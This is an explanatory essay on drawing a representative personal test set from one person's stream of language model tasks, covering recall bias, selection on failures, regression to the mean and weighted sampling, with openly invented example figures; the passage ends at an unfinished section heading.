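# Drawing a representative sample from one person's stream of language model tasks

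## What a personal test set is meant to estimate

A personal test set is a small collection of tasks that one person uses to find out which large language model serves her best. Most published comparisons of models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score many models. For a personal test set, the user takes a few dozen tasks of the kind she really gives to models, runs each candidate on them, grades the answers and compares the averages. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, ezyang recommends that programmers keep such a set, so that they can spend a few dollars testing each new model and decide whether to switch.

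How well the test set represents all her tasks depends on which ones she picks. Choosing a few dozen cases to represent a much larger number is a standard problem in survey statistics, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

### Terms

A personal test set is drawn from a person's larger *task stream*, which is everything she asks of language models over a period, in chronological order. Each *task* in the stream is one piece of work she wanted done, however many messages it took, so a translation that needed four rounds of correction counts once. An *item* is a task she has put into the test set, along with the context (files, earlier messages, instructions) a model needs to attempt it again.

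She has to draw items from a list of tasks from the stream, called the *sampling frame*, and a task missing from the frame can't enter the test set. The *inclusion probability* of a task on the frame is its chance of being selected. If she draws 50 tasks at random from a frame of 1,000, each has an inclusion probability of 5%. If she picks items by hand, the chances are unequal, and she can't correct for them afterwards because she doesn't know what they are.

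The *stakes* of a task are the difference in value to the person between having it done well and having it done badly. A model's *frequency score* is its average success over the stream with every task counted equally, and its *stake-weighted score* is the same average with each task weighted in proportion to its stakes.

### An example user

The user in this table is invented, and so are all the figures. They cover 90 days and 1,000 tasks.

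| Task type (invented data) | Tasks | Stakes per task | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 500 | 1 | 96% | 90% |
| Writing tasks | 300 | 3 | 90% | 88% |
| Code changes | 150 | 10 | 70% | 80% |
| Decisions about money, health or law | 50 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| **Frequency score** | 1,000 | | **88.5%** | **87.2%** |

Stakes are measured in lookups, so a decision that goes wrong does her as much harm as 60 lookups that go wrong. The frequency score is the sum of the success rates on each type, weighted by that type's share of the stream. For model A that is 0.50 × 96 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.5, and the same sum for model B gives 87.15. A real user would not know the two right-hand columns. She builds the test set to estimate them, or at least the bottom row.

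### Why a public ranking may not carry over

Suppose a public benchmark contained the same four types of task in equal numbers. Model A would score 79.0% and model B 83.3%, so B would top the ranking. That ranking reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks, which has half the user's proportion of lookups and five times the user's proportion of decisions.

Existing benchmarks lean towards programming. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched a sample of tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (language models that act through software tools) to a US government catalogue of occupations. Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and law for 0.3%.

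Employment only roughly indicates what people ask of language models. Usage records are a closer guide, and they differ greatly between products. Gizmodo put programming at 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT in mid-2025, while The Decoder put coding at 35% of conversations with Claude in February 2026. The exact ratio means little because the units differ, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The mix also varies with the occasion. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete or create something when they are at work as when they are not.

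A benchmark can also cover the user's subject without testing what she wants to know about it. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations and finds that the benchmarks emphasise science and fact lookup, whereas users wanted applied knowledge and structured explanations. In *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that benchmark results provide little information about how a model will do on real uses that look very different from the tested ones.

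A person's mix of tasks wouldn't matter for choosing a model if one model were best at everything, and there is decent evidence that this is sometimes the case. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark from real user queries for each of 143 work activities and ran ten models on them. The rankings were similar across benchmarks. One model had a statistically clear lead on 37 of the benchmarks, and on 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120B. A person choosing among those ten models could ignore her own mix of tasks and lose very little.

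How well that result applies to her depends on which models she is choosing between. The ten models ranged from small, cheap ones to large ones, and differences that large tend to show up on any task. The scores also came from a language model that judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer, not whether it did the job. A user who has already narrowed the choice to two strong models, as she has with models A and B, has less reason to expect one of them to be better at every task.

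Individual users' rankings of models, however, agreed only weakly with the overall ranking in one study, though the individual rankings rest on little data. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) took 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and compared each user's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.43 when votes were turned into ratings with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. The users averaged 59 queries each and the ratings covered 20 models, which leaves roughly six appearances per model, so their rankings would agree poorly with the overall one even if every user had exactly the same needs. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry picks up individual taste better than Elo does, but noise seems at least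 as good an explanation for its lower correlation. They have firmer evidence that people ask for different things, since one user's queries fell into four topics and another's into more than twenty.

Wording matters as well as topic. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers, of whom 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They then rewrote standard coding problems to suit described users and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. When they compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner, one model's share of wins rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalised ones, but only to 6% on neutral rewrites. The size of this swing is unreliable because the users were fictional and the judges were language models, but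 the result is still a good reason to keep the user's own words and context in each item instead of cleaning them up.

The other difference between her results and a benchmark's is how much each task counts. Under plain averaging, a wrong film release date and a wrong drug dose both count as one failure. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) treats the size of errors as critically important once a model is in real use, and lists the failure to measure catastrophic errors among the possible reasons why models do well on benchmarks and badly in deployment. Wang and colleagues made a similar correction for the whole economy by comparing benchmark effort with total pay as well as headcount, and found management to be the most notable of the valuable fields that benchmarks neglect. One user can weight her own tasks in the same way if she is willing to estimate, as a number, how much harm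 a mistake on each would do her.

### The target

What the user wants to know is how much good each model would do her over the tasks she has yet to ask. Write $s_i$ for the stakes of future task $i$ and $p_i(m)$ for the chance that model $m$ does it well. The total value of the model over $N$ future tasks is then

$$V(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, p_i(m),$$

measured from the baseline of a model that does everything badly. Price and speed are separate matters, which she can set against $V$ once she has it. If all her tasks had the same stakes, ranking models by $V$ and ranking them by frequency score would give the same order. In the example the stakes run from 1 to 60, and model B comes out ahead once they count.

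A person can't sample her future tasks, so the estimate takes two steps. She uses a few dozen items to represent her tasks from the last 90 days, then assumes that those tasks represent the ones to come. Sampling theory covers the first step, but the second depends on her future tasks resembling her recent ones, which no sampling method can guarantee.

A personal test set is good if it recovers the figure the user needs, whereas designers of public benchmarks prize difficulty. Half of this user's tasks are lookups, and model A gets 96% of them right. The lookups A passes still belong in an estimate of the frequency score, because leaving them out would understate both models' scores, especially A's. If her failures are all about equally serious, a set that gives scores near 88.5 and 87.2 is good enough, even if many of its items are easy. If some failures are much more serious than others,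 she needs the stake-weighted score, and even a set that recovers the frequency score perfectly can lead her to choose the wrong model.

### Bias and chance error

An estimate from a test set can be wrong because of bias or chance error. *Bias* is the error that would remain after averaging the results of many repetitions of the same procedure. *Chance error* is the variation around that average caused by which tasks happened to be sampled. Adding more items reduces chance error but not bias.

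The example shows how large both are. With 50 items drawn at random from the stream, the standard error of model A's frequency score (the typical size of the chance error) is $\sqrt{0.885 \times 0.115 / 50}$, or 4.5 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it to 2.3 points takes four times as many items, or 200. Fifty items are far too few to distinguish 88.5 from 87.2. The same limit appears in published work. Wan and colleagues built 143 benchmarks of 50 queries each, and on 106 of them no model had a clear lead.

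As the benchmark with equal numbers of each task type grows, its score for model A converges to 79.0%, which is 9.5 points lower than what she would see. For model B the error is 3.9 points. The bias differs between the models, so it doesn't cancel when she compares them, and here it reverses their order. On average, 12 items drawn at random from her own stream would estimate A's frequency score more closely than an unlimited number of items from that benchmark. For B, where the bias is smaller, it would take 74 items.

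In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe any benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and give AIME as an example of bias. This mathematics exam forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it won't predict how the model handles larger numbers, and adding more AIME problems won't help. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 17.1% used any random sampling and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. For most of the others, a reader has no estimate of the chance error and little protection against bias.

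Whether a sample is biased depends on what it is supposed to estimate. Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of Claude users to their usage records. It drew up to 20 of each respondent's sessions at random and, to limit chance error, dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. Roughly 30% of them worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employment. The sample therefore represents American workers poorly, and another 9,700 people recruited the same way would be off by about as much. But 30% is close to those occupations' share of Claude use, so the same sample may represent Claude use adequately in this respect.

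Bias enters a personal test set mostly when the user lists her tasks and when she picks from that list. A task missing from the list has an inclusion probability of zero, and if the missing tasks differ from the rest, the score is wrong by an amount she can't estimate from the test set. Picking by hand causes similar bias because she doesn't know the inclusion probabilities. If she deliberately drew some types of task more heavily than others and knows by how much, weighting restores the proportions, but if she misjudges the stakes, the weights skew the stake-weighted score towards the wrong tasks. Chance error depends mainly on how many items she draws and how she divides them among the task types. Very uneven weights increase it because the average then depends mostly on a few heavily weighted items.

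## Choosing tasks from memory

The easiest way to build a personal test set is for the user to list from memory what she uses the model for. She needs no records, she can finish in half an hour, and the tasks are ones she really had. But her memory serves as the sampling frame, so a task's inclusion probability is the chance that she thinks of it while writing. That chance is probably much higher for a difficult decision from last week than for any one of several hundred lookups.

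### How the list comes about

Survey researchers often ask people how many times they have done something ordinary, such as eating out. *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) reviews what people do between hearing such a question and answering it. A user listing her tasks from memory goes through much the same steps.

The example user starts by deciding what the question covers. In a British readership survey that Schwarz describes, people took "looked at" a newspaper to mean anything from seeing it on a bookstall to reading it fairly thoroughly. The word "use" is just as vague. If she takes it to mean a proper piece of work, she won't count a ten-second question about a film's release date, and she will drop her lookups, half her task stream, before trying to remember any of them.

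She then searches her memory. According to Schwarz, people have detailed memories of rare and very important events, but their frequent activities blend into a general impression. Even serious events, such as periods of unemployment, can blend this way, and people recall a single period more accurately than several. The example user knows that she looks things up all the time, but she can't recall most of her 500 lookups individually.

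In an experiment, Sudman and Schwarz asked people how often they had eaten dinner in restaurants. When the question covered only the previous month, 62% said they had tried to remember particular visits. When it covered three months, 32% said they had done this and 56% said they had estimated. Other participants answered separately for each kind of restaurant over three months, and 54% of them mixed the two methods, remembering visits to the kinds they rarely went to and estimating the rest.

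A survey can use an estimate such as "five or six lookups a day," but a test set needs the actual tasks, with their wording and context, for a model to attempt. When a person remembers common tasks only as an estimate, they either leave those tasks off the list or make up typical examples, which are usually tidier than the real ones.

A user's memory of when things happened is also unreliable. In the restaurant experiment, people reported 13.7 visits for the previous month, but the three-month answers implied only 7 to 9 a month. People may have forgotten the older visits, or counted some of them in the last month. A user could likewise leave out a routine task from ten weeks ago, or include a memorable one from half a year ago in a list that should cover 90 days.

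If older tasks are harder to recall, the list will overrepresent recent ones. The evidence for this is less direct than for blending. Schwarz reports that people recall more when they start from the latest occurrence and work backwards, presumably because they remember recent occurrences in more detail and each one helps them recall an earlier one. This suggests that recent tasks are easier to recall, but it doesn't show how large the difference is over 90 days.

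She may also leave tasks out on purpose. Survey respondents sometimes edit answers that would make them look bad, and she might omit a question about her health or an email she felt she should have written herself. She has less reason to do this if nobody else will see the list.

### Ease of recall and frequency

A user who notices that her list looks odd might try to correct it by estimating how common each type of task is and adding items where she has too few. But the same memory bias that distorted the list can also distort her estimates.

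Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, since common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it goes wrong when examples come to mind easily for some other reason.

In one of their experiments, fame made some names easier to remember. Participants heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some participants wrote down every name they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others, so a famous name had an inclusion probability of about 65% and a less famous one about 42%. Other participants judged whether the recording had more men's or women's names, and 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

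Trying harder may not help. In another experiment, most participants thought that five letters, including K, appear more often as the first letter of English words than as the third. All five are more common as the third letter. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy made no difference.

People's sense of frequency isn't always this bad. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which people watched long series of events, such as coloured lights coming on, and judged their relative frequencies quite accurately. The example user can probably tell that she asks for more lookups than decisions. But to correct her list, she would need to know that the ratio is ten to one rather than three to one. She would also need to recover the lookups she forgot, which she can't do just by estimating their number accurately.

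### Self-reports compared with usage records

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, tested directly whether people know what they ask language models for. They studied personal questions, such as whether to quit a job, and sorted them by the role the user gives the model. The eight roles come in four pairs, each with an "oracle" role, in which the model supplies the answer, and a role in which it helps the user reach their own. For example, someone who asks for a plan for the evening is using the model as a "decision-maker", while someone who asks for a few options is using it as a "strategist".

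The participants were 52 users of ChatGPT or Claude. Before seeing any data, they ranked the roles by how often they used each one. They then downloaded their chat histories and ran them through a tool that used a language model to label the 140,834 messages.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Random picks from the eight roles would have given six or seven correct answers. When a participant placed a non-oracle role in her top three, it was actually in her bottom three 40% of the time. A role picked at random would be there 37.5% of the time (three in eight), so these self-reports were about as informative as a random pick, though the comparison is rough because the roles weren't equally common. For oracle roles, the figure was only 12%.

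The errors leaned in one direction. Across the whole group, "decision-maker" came first in the records but fourth in the self-reports. "Deliberator", where the model sets out considerations without judging between them, came second to last in the records but second in the self-reports. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people don't notice a habit that grows gradually. They also mention that people dislike thinking about things that threaten their self-image. This seems at least as likely, since asking for help with thinking is more flattering than asking what to do.

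A user listing her types of task would probably do better than these participants, because a code change is easier to tell from a legal question than "what should I do?" is from "what are my options?". The study can't confirm this, because it set aside coding and factual questions as not applicable. Some of the mismatch may also come from the labels. Human annotators agreed with the labelling model on a little over 70% of examples, so closely ranked roles could be in the wrong order. However, 51 of the 52 participants accepted the analysis of their own use as accurate.

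The participants were also an unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 met the criteria, which included regularly using a model for personal matters, and 52 of those finished. It isn't clear whether people willing to complete the survey know their own habits better or worse than others do.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with the chat histories of 24 donors. It covered ordinary types of task such as writing and coding. Sessions per day and minutes per session matched closely, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week.

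The kinds of use differed much more. The median survey respondent named two broad types of task, while the median chat history contained four. Coding was 37.5 percentage points less common in the survey than in the histories, and language help and translation were 41.7 points less common. The share of people whose typical prompt was one short sentence was also 42 points lower in the survey. Voncken attributes these differences to people forgetting brief exchanges and remembering longer, more finished pieces of work. This fits what Schwarz found about routine behaviour, and it would make people especially likely to forget lookups.

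But Voncken didn't link survey answers to histories, so the thesis can't show that any individual misremembered. The donors may have used ChatGPT for more things. The survey also asked what people usually did, which invites a short answer. Still, many people would expect coding to be among the more memorable uses, so the result for coding is a reason for users not to assume they know which types of task they have forgotten.

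Even the agreement on the amount of use may be misleading, because the medians of two groups can match while the individuals in them are far off. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, collected 106 effect sizes from studies that had both self-reports and logs of digital media use, mostly on phones. Of these, 66 compared how much people said they used a medium with how much they did. The pooled correlation was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.42. Squaring it gives 0.14, so the self-reports accounted for about a seventh of the variation between people. (The other 40 effect sizes concerned questionnaires about problematic use, which correlated even less with the logs, at 0.25.)

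Parry and colleagues also compared average self-reports with average logged use in 49 cases. Three self-reports came within 5% of the log, 23 were higher and 23 were lower, so a user could not apply a standard correction to her own estimate. Some of the disagreement will come from errors in the logs, which can count background activity as use. These studies measured how much people used a medium, not what they used it for, so they support the general point about self-reports but don't show how wrong a remembered list of tasks would be.

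Working with a model may also leave a weaker memory than working alone. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think up solutions to set problems and write a sentence about each one, using a chatbot for some of the steps. About a week later, they showed each participant the sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. Participants recognised an estimated 97.6% of the solutions they had produced alone, compared with 87.9% of those where the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence.

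They were worse at remembering where an idea had come from, getting it right 65.8% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence unaided, they were right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A user could therefore leave a task off her list because she believes she did it herself.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a user's list. Recognising a sentence is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so she would probably miss far more than 12% of her tasks. But the researchers chose the problems, and people may well remember their own better. Participants who had the chatbot's help with ideas also had to paste its text in, which takes less effort than much real use.

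### A recalled test set in numbers

Suppose the example user recalls 1% of her lookups, 3% of her writing tasks, 10% of her code changes and 40% of her decisions. These rates, which are invented, give the third column of the table below. The last column shows what she would list after a burst of coding. Both columns assume that, within each type, the tasks she recalls are as easy for the models as the ones she forgets.

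| Task type (invented data) | Tasks in the stream | Listed when striking tasks come to mind | Listed after a burst of coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 500 (50%) | 5 (10%) | 10 (21%) |
| Writing tasks | 300 (30%) | 9 (18%) | 6 (13%) |
| Code changes | 150 (15%) | 15 (31%) | 31 (65%) |
| Decisions | 50 (5%) | 20 (41%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 49 | 48 |
| **Model A's average** | 88.5% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
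| **Model B's average** | 87.2% | 80.4% | 83.0% |

When she lists the striking tasks that come to mind, she gets 49 tasks, and 41% of them are decisions instead of 5%. Model A's average on the list is $(5 \times 96 + 9 \times 90 + 15 \times 70 + 20 \times 60)/49$, or 72.2%, which is 16.3 points below its frequency score. Model B's score falls less because B is better at decisions. B leads by eight points on this list, although A's frequency score is about one point higher.

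The standard error of A's score was 4.5 points with 50 items drawn at random, and the error from recall is more than three times as large. If she spent another evening on the list and doubled all four recall rates, she would have 98 tasks, but the estimate would still be 72.2%.

These recall rates make a decision 40 times as likely to come to mind as a lookup, whereas a famous name in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was 1.5 times as likely to be recalled as a less famous one. If decisions were 1.5 times as likely to come to mind as each of the other three types, A's score would fall by less than a point, to 87.7%, and A would still lead. But those participants had just heard the names, while the user is looking back over 90 days of routine use, so her recall may be more biased than theirs. A bias much smaller than 40 to 1 could still mislead her, because B overtakes A once decisions are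 more than 2.8 times as likely to come to mind as each of the other types.

Now suppose that the ease of recall depends only on how recent a task is. She has spent the last nine days finishing a program, and in that time she made 100 of her 150 code changes and asked for nothing else. She recalls 30% of the tasks from those nine days and 2% of everything earlier. Code changes then make up 65% of her list instead of 15%, A's average is 77.7%, and B leads again. If she had made the list before the project began, it would have contained far less code, though it was meant to describe the same person's needs. (A user whose work is changing may have good reason to give recent tasks extra weight, but then she chooses the weight herself.)

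A burst of similar tasks may distort her list less than this. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which people judged a repeated item more frequent when its repetitions were spread out than when they came close together. She could remember a hundred code changes made in nine days as a single project, and so recall fewer than 30 of them.

The list full of decisions ranks B first, as the stake-weighted score does, because the assumed recall rates rise with the stakes. But the importance of decisions doesn't justify using that list. If she also weighted its items by stakes, she would count the stakes twice, and she can't rely on high-stakes tasks coming to mind. Decisions carry about half the total stakes in her stream, but the list she makes after the burst of coding includes only one decision.

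### What memory can supply

Some tasks are recorded only in the user's memory, such as a question she typed into a friend's phone or one from an account she has since deleted. She also remembers what happened as a result of an answer, which she needs to know to estimate the stakes. A log might contain a letter that a model drafted for her, but only she knows that a mistake in it led to a week of phone calls. People recall consequences like this best, because rare and important events stay separate in memory.

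If she has only her memory to go on, she can search it more effectively. In a review, Schwarz suggests asking about a short period and one kind of task at a time. What happened, where, and who was involved are much better cues than dates. Sudman and Schwarz's participants reported 26.0 restaurant visits when asked about each kind of restaurant separately, against 20.5 when asked a single general question. But people tend to leave out whatever the cues don't mention, even if the last question asks about anything "other". Keeping a diary as the tasks happen would avoid the problem of recall, though diaries have their own failings.

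Better cues may help her recall more tasks, but she still won't know the inclusion probabilities. If she did, she could undo the bias. With the recall rates from the first example, each lookup on her list would stand for 100 lookups, each writing task for 33.3, each code change for 10 and each decision for 2.5. The weighted counts would again be 500, 300, 150 and 50 tasks, and A's score would return to 88.5%.

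But a list of remembered tasks doesn't show how many she forgot, so she would have to guess the recall rates. Suppose she gets three of them right but guesses that she recalls 5% of her lookups when the true figure is 1%. Each lookup on her list then counts as 20 lookups instead of 100, and the corrected scores are 83.5% for A and 85.3% for B, which still puts the models in the wrong order. If she has forgotten a whole type of task, she can't correct for it by reweighting, because the list has no tasks of that type.

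She could use counts from a log to correct the mix of task types, but the five lookups she remembered might still be unlike the other 495. If the log is good enough to count lookups, she can draw her sample of lookups from it too.

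## Choosing tasks because the model failed or because they stood out

A user who has her chat history doesn't have to rely on memory, but she can bias the test set just as badly by hand-picking tasks from that history. People who build personal test sets tend to pick tasks that a model got wrong or that they found interesting. Picking tasks by how a model did on them is called *selection on outcome*, and it can severely distort a score because the score is an average of outcomes.

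### Two published practices

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) presents nearly 100 tests that Carlini took from his own conversations with models. They include turning a Python function into a faster C one, writing database queries from English sentences and working out how a piece of data is encoded. Most of the tests run the code a model writes and check what it does. Some of his real tasks depended too much on context for a program to grade, so he wrote new questions that kept the essence of the originals. He also included a few tests that he calls completely useless, such as converting ten film titles into emoji, which he finds fun.

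Carlini calls the result "a benchmark for me" and points out that other people ask for other things. He also types his questions as he normally would, without the elaborate instructions that benchmark designers use to get the best out of a model. But he gives no rule for which conversations became tests, and the number of tests of each kind doesn't match how often he makes that kind of request. At least three tests, about 3% of the set, involve an assembly language (a very low-level programming language) that he had just invented. That is too many unless about 3% of his requests are like that.

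ezyang, writing in April 2025, built on Carlini's set and added a stricter rule, which is to include a task only if a leading model failed it. Such a task is easy enough that ezyang expected a model to manage it, but hard enough that one of the best did not. One example was a program to turn a recording of a terminal session into plain-text frames. The model got the timing of the frames wrong until the prompt explained it, and ezyang thought that the explanation shouldn't have been necessary. The rule also saves work, because the user already has a wrong answer and a reason for rejecting it, and can turn that reason into an automatic check.

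### What a set of failures is good for

An item that two strong models both pass provides no evidence about which is better, and most items in a random sample from the example user's stream would be like this. If models A and B failed independently within each task type, they would both pass about 776 of her 1,000 tasks and both fail about 20. Only the other 204 would separate them. Tasks that one good model has already failed are an easy place to look for differences between other good models.

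Failures are also the right tasks for checking whether a known fault has been fixed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to the system a developer is improving often have effects large enough to show up in a set that small. The same guide distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which cover tasks the system already handles and should have a pass rate near 100%. A developer who fixed failures without running regression tests could break other things without noticing.

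Anthropic also claims that turning user-reported failures into tests ensures that the set reflects actual usage. The set does contain tasks that users really asked for, but not in the proportions in which they asked for them, and a user choosing a model needs those proportions. Carlini doesn't claim to have them. ezyang recommends such a set for choosing a model, but remarks that most of the self-contained questions in ordinary use would never enter it, because the model can answer them.

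### The 115 failures

Suppose the example user did all 1,000 of her tasks with model A and follows ezyang's rule. Model A failed 115 of them, and these become her test set. The last two columns of the table are expected numbers, calculated on the assumption that model B's failures are independent of A's within each task type.

| Task type (invented data) | Tasks | A failed | Share of A's failures | B passes, of those A failed | B fails, of those A passed |
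|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 500 | 20 | 17% | 18.0 | 48.0 |
| Writing tasks | 300 | 30 | 26% | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Code changes | 150 | 45 | 39% | 36.0 | 21.0 |
| Decisions | 50 | 20 | 17% | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 115 | | **95.4** | **108.9** |

This set contains only tasks that A failed, so A scores 0 on it, while B scores 95.4 out of 115, or 83%. Yet A has the higher frequency score, at 88.5% against 87.2%. B passes about 95 tasks that A failed but fails about 109 that A passed, and the set leaves out those 109. The set also has the wrong mix of tasks, with lookups at 17% instead of the stream's 50% and code changes at 39% instead of 15%.

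The set agrees with the stake-weighted score only by luck, because under this rule whichever model she has been using loses. If she had done the same tasks with B, she would have collected about 128 failures, on which B scores 0% and A scores 85%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a milder version of this in published datasets. They took four datasets of language questions and removed the questions that were easy for one model, as judged by simple classifiers trained on that model's internal representations. They did this with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on the remaining questions. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers had filtered the questions with that model, and none rose.

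The rankings were unstable in general. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Phang and colleagues point out that when scores are this low and close together, a few lucky answers can reorder the models, so some of the instability may be noise. The same cause applies to a personal test set, but the size of the effects won't carry over, because the models were small by today's standards and the questions had fixed answers.

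Hard questions were also more likely to be bad. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less the human annotators had agreed about the answers to the remaining questions. A user who collects failures will likewise collect her own grading mistakes. Suppose she misjudges 2% of all answers. She then records about 18 of A's 885 good answers as failures, along with 113 real failures, so A did well on nearly 14% of the tasks in her test set. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises developers to suspect the task before the model.

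### Shared failures and chance failures

Real models don't fail independently, because vague requests and obscure information make some tasks hard for all of them. B will therefore probably fail more of the 115 tasks that A failed than in the table. This narrows the gap on the test set, but B fails only 30 code changes and 12 or 13 decisions in the whole stream, whereas A fails 45 and 20. Even with the most overlap possible, B would still pass about 22 of the 115 tasks, or 20%, while A would pass none.

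At the other extreme, B might pass every task that A failed. Its score on the set could therefore be anything from 20% to 100%, even though its frequency score would be 87.2% in every case. A high score may only mean that B's weaknesses are different from A's. A new version of A could do worse on the set than an unrelated model of equal quality, because it is more likely to share A's weaknesses.

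Some of A's failures will also have been bad luck. A model's answers usually vary from one run to the next, and ezyang notes that rerunning a prompt can turn a failure into a pass. If A runs the 115 tasks a second time, its score depends on how much of the first result was chance. If A's result on each task never varies, it scores 0 again. If all tasks of a type are equally hard for A, and only chance decided which ones it failed, it passes 96% of the 20 lookups, 90% of the 30 writing tasks and so on, for an expected score of 89.7 out of 115, or 78%.

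This is *regression to the mean*. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, even though nothing about them has changed. This can mislead anyone who uses a set of failures to test a new prompt. Testing new prompts is why ezyang started building tests. The user rewrites her instructions, runs the set again, sees A go from 0 to 40%, and credits the new wording. To find out whether the wording helped, she has to run the old prompt again too, preferably several times, and compare the two fresh scores.

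Rerunning A reduces the bias in its comparison with B but doesn't remove it. Even if all of A's failures were due to chance, A would score 78% and B 83%, the reverse of their order by frequency score. The remaining bias comes from the mix of tasks, since code changes and decisions make up 57% of the set and B is better at both.

### Drawing from the passes as well

The user can keep her interest in failures and still get an unbiased score. She splits the log into the 115 tasks that A failed and the 885 that it passed, draws items at random from each group, and runs every model on both. She then weights each group's result by its share of the log. If $\bar{y}_{\text{failed}}(m)$ and $\bar{y}_{\text{passed}}(m)$ are the proportions of items that model $m$ gets right in the two groups, the estimate of its frequency score is

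$$\hat{F}(m) = 0.115 \, \bar{y}_{\text{failed}}(m) + 0.885 \, \bar{y}_{\text{passed}}(m).$$

The next table gives the average result of this procedure with 25 items from each group, using A's original results and the independence assumption for B.

| Group (invented data) | Items | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks A failed | 25 | 0.115 | 0% | 83.0% |
| Tasks A passed | 25 | 0.885 | 100% | 87.7% |
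| **Unweighted average** | 50 | | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| **Weighted average** | 50 | | **88.5%** | **87.2%** |

B still appears to be far ahead if she leaves out the weights, but using them makes both scores right on average. Taking so many failures makes her estimates somewhat less precise, because only 25 items now represent 885 tasks. The standard error of B's score is 5.9 points, compared with 4.7 for 50 items drawn from the whole log. But she also gets 25 hard items, and she can look at those results separately to learn about A's faults.

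If she runs A again, she has to include both the tasks it failed and the tasks it passed. If chance explains all the failures, A's second run scores 78.0% on the first group and 89.9% on the second, and the weighted average is still 88.5%. If she reran only the failures and gave A full marks for the rest, she would get 97.5%.

Weighting cannot correct a set that contains only failures, because the tasks A passed have an inclusion probability of zero and no item represents them. When she draws 25 items from each group, a failed task has an inclusion probability of 25/115 and represents 4.6 tasks, while a passed task has one of 25/885 and represents 35.4. From failures alone, she can only work out a range for B's frequency score. B passes about 95 of the 115 failures, so its score lies between 9.5%, if it fails everything that A passed, and 98.0%, if it passes all of it. B would have to pass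 89.2% of the missing tasks to match A, and the set contains no evidence about whether it does.

The best argument for using failures alone assumes that a newer, stronger model will pass everything the old one did, which is what regression tests exist to check. If that were true, the failures would be enough, and a new model that passed 60% of A's failures and all of A's successes would have a frequency score of 95.4%. A small sample of A's successes can't confirm the assumption. If the new model passed 25 out of 25 tasks drawn from A's successes, its true failure rate on that group could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence). That would be about 100 tasks lost, against 69 gained.

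### Thumbs-down marks

The split requires the user to know which of A's answers were failures, and few people judge a thousand answers. The thumbs-down button in chat products offers a shortcut, but Anthropic's guide describes this feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and skewed towards severe problems, and adds that users rarely explain what went wrong.

Suppose the example user pressed the button for 1 of A's 20 failures on lookups, 3 of the 30 on writing tasks, 9 of the 45 on code changes and 10 of the 20 on decisions. If she treats those 23 tasks as A's failures and everything else as a success, A's frequency score is 97.7%. Decisions make up 43% of the marked tasks, compared with 17% of the real failures. She noticed some of the unmarked errors and didn't bother to report them. She never noticed others, such as a wrong release date that she believed, so reporting every error she noticed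 would still miss them.

The marks are still useful for dividing up the log, as long as she doesn't also use them as grades. She can draw from the 23 marked tasks and the 977 unmarked ones, properly judge only the answers she draws, and weight the results from the two groups by 0.023 and 0.977. About 9% of the unmarked tasks are failures, and judging the sample will turn up some of them. The weighted estimate is right on average, however erratically she used the button.

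### What people post about

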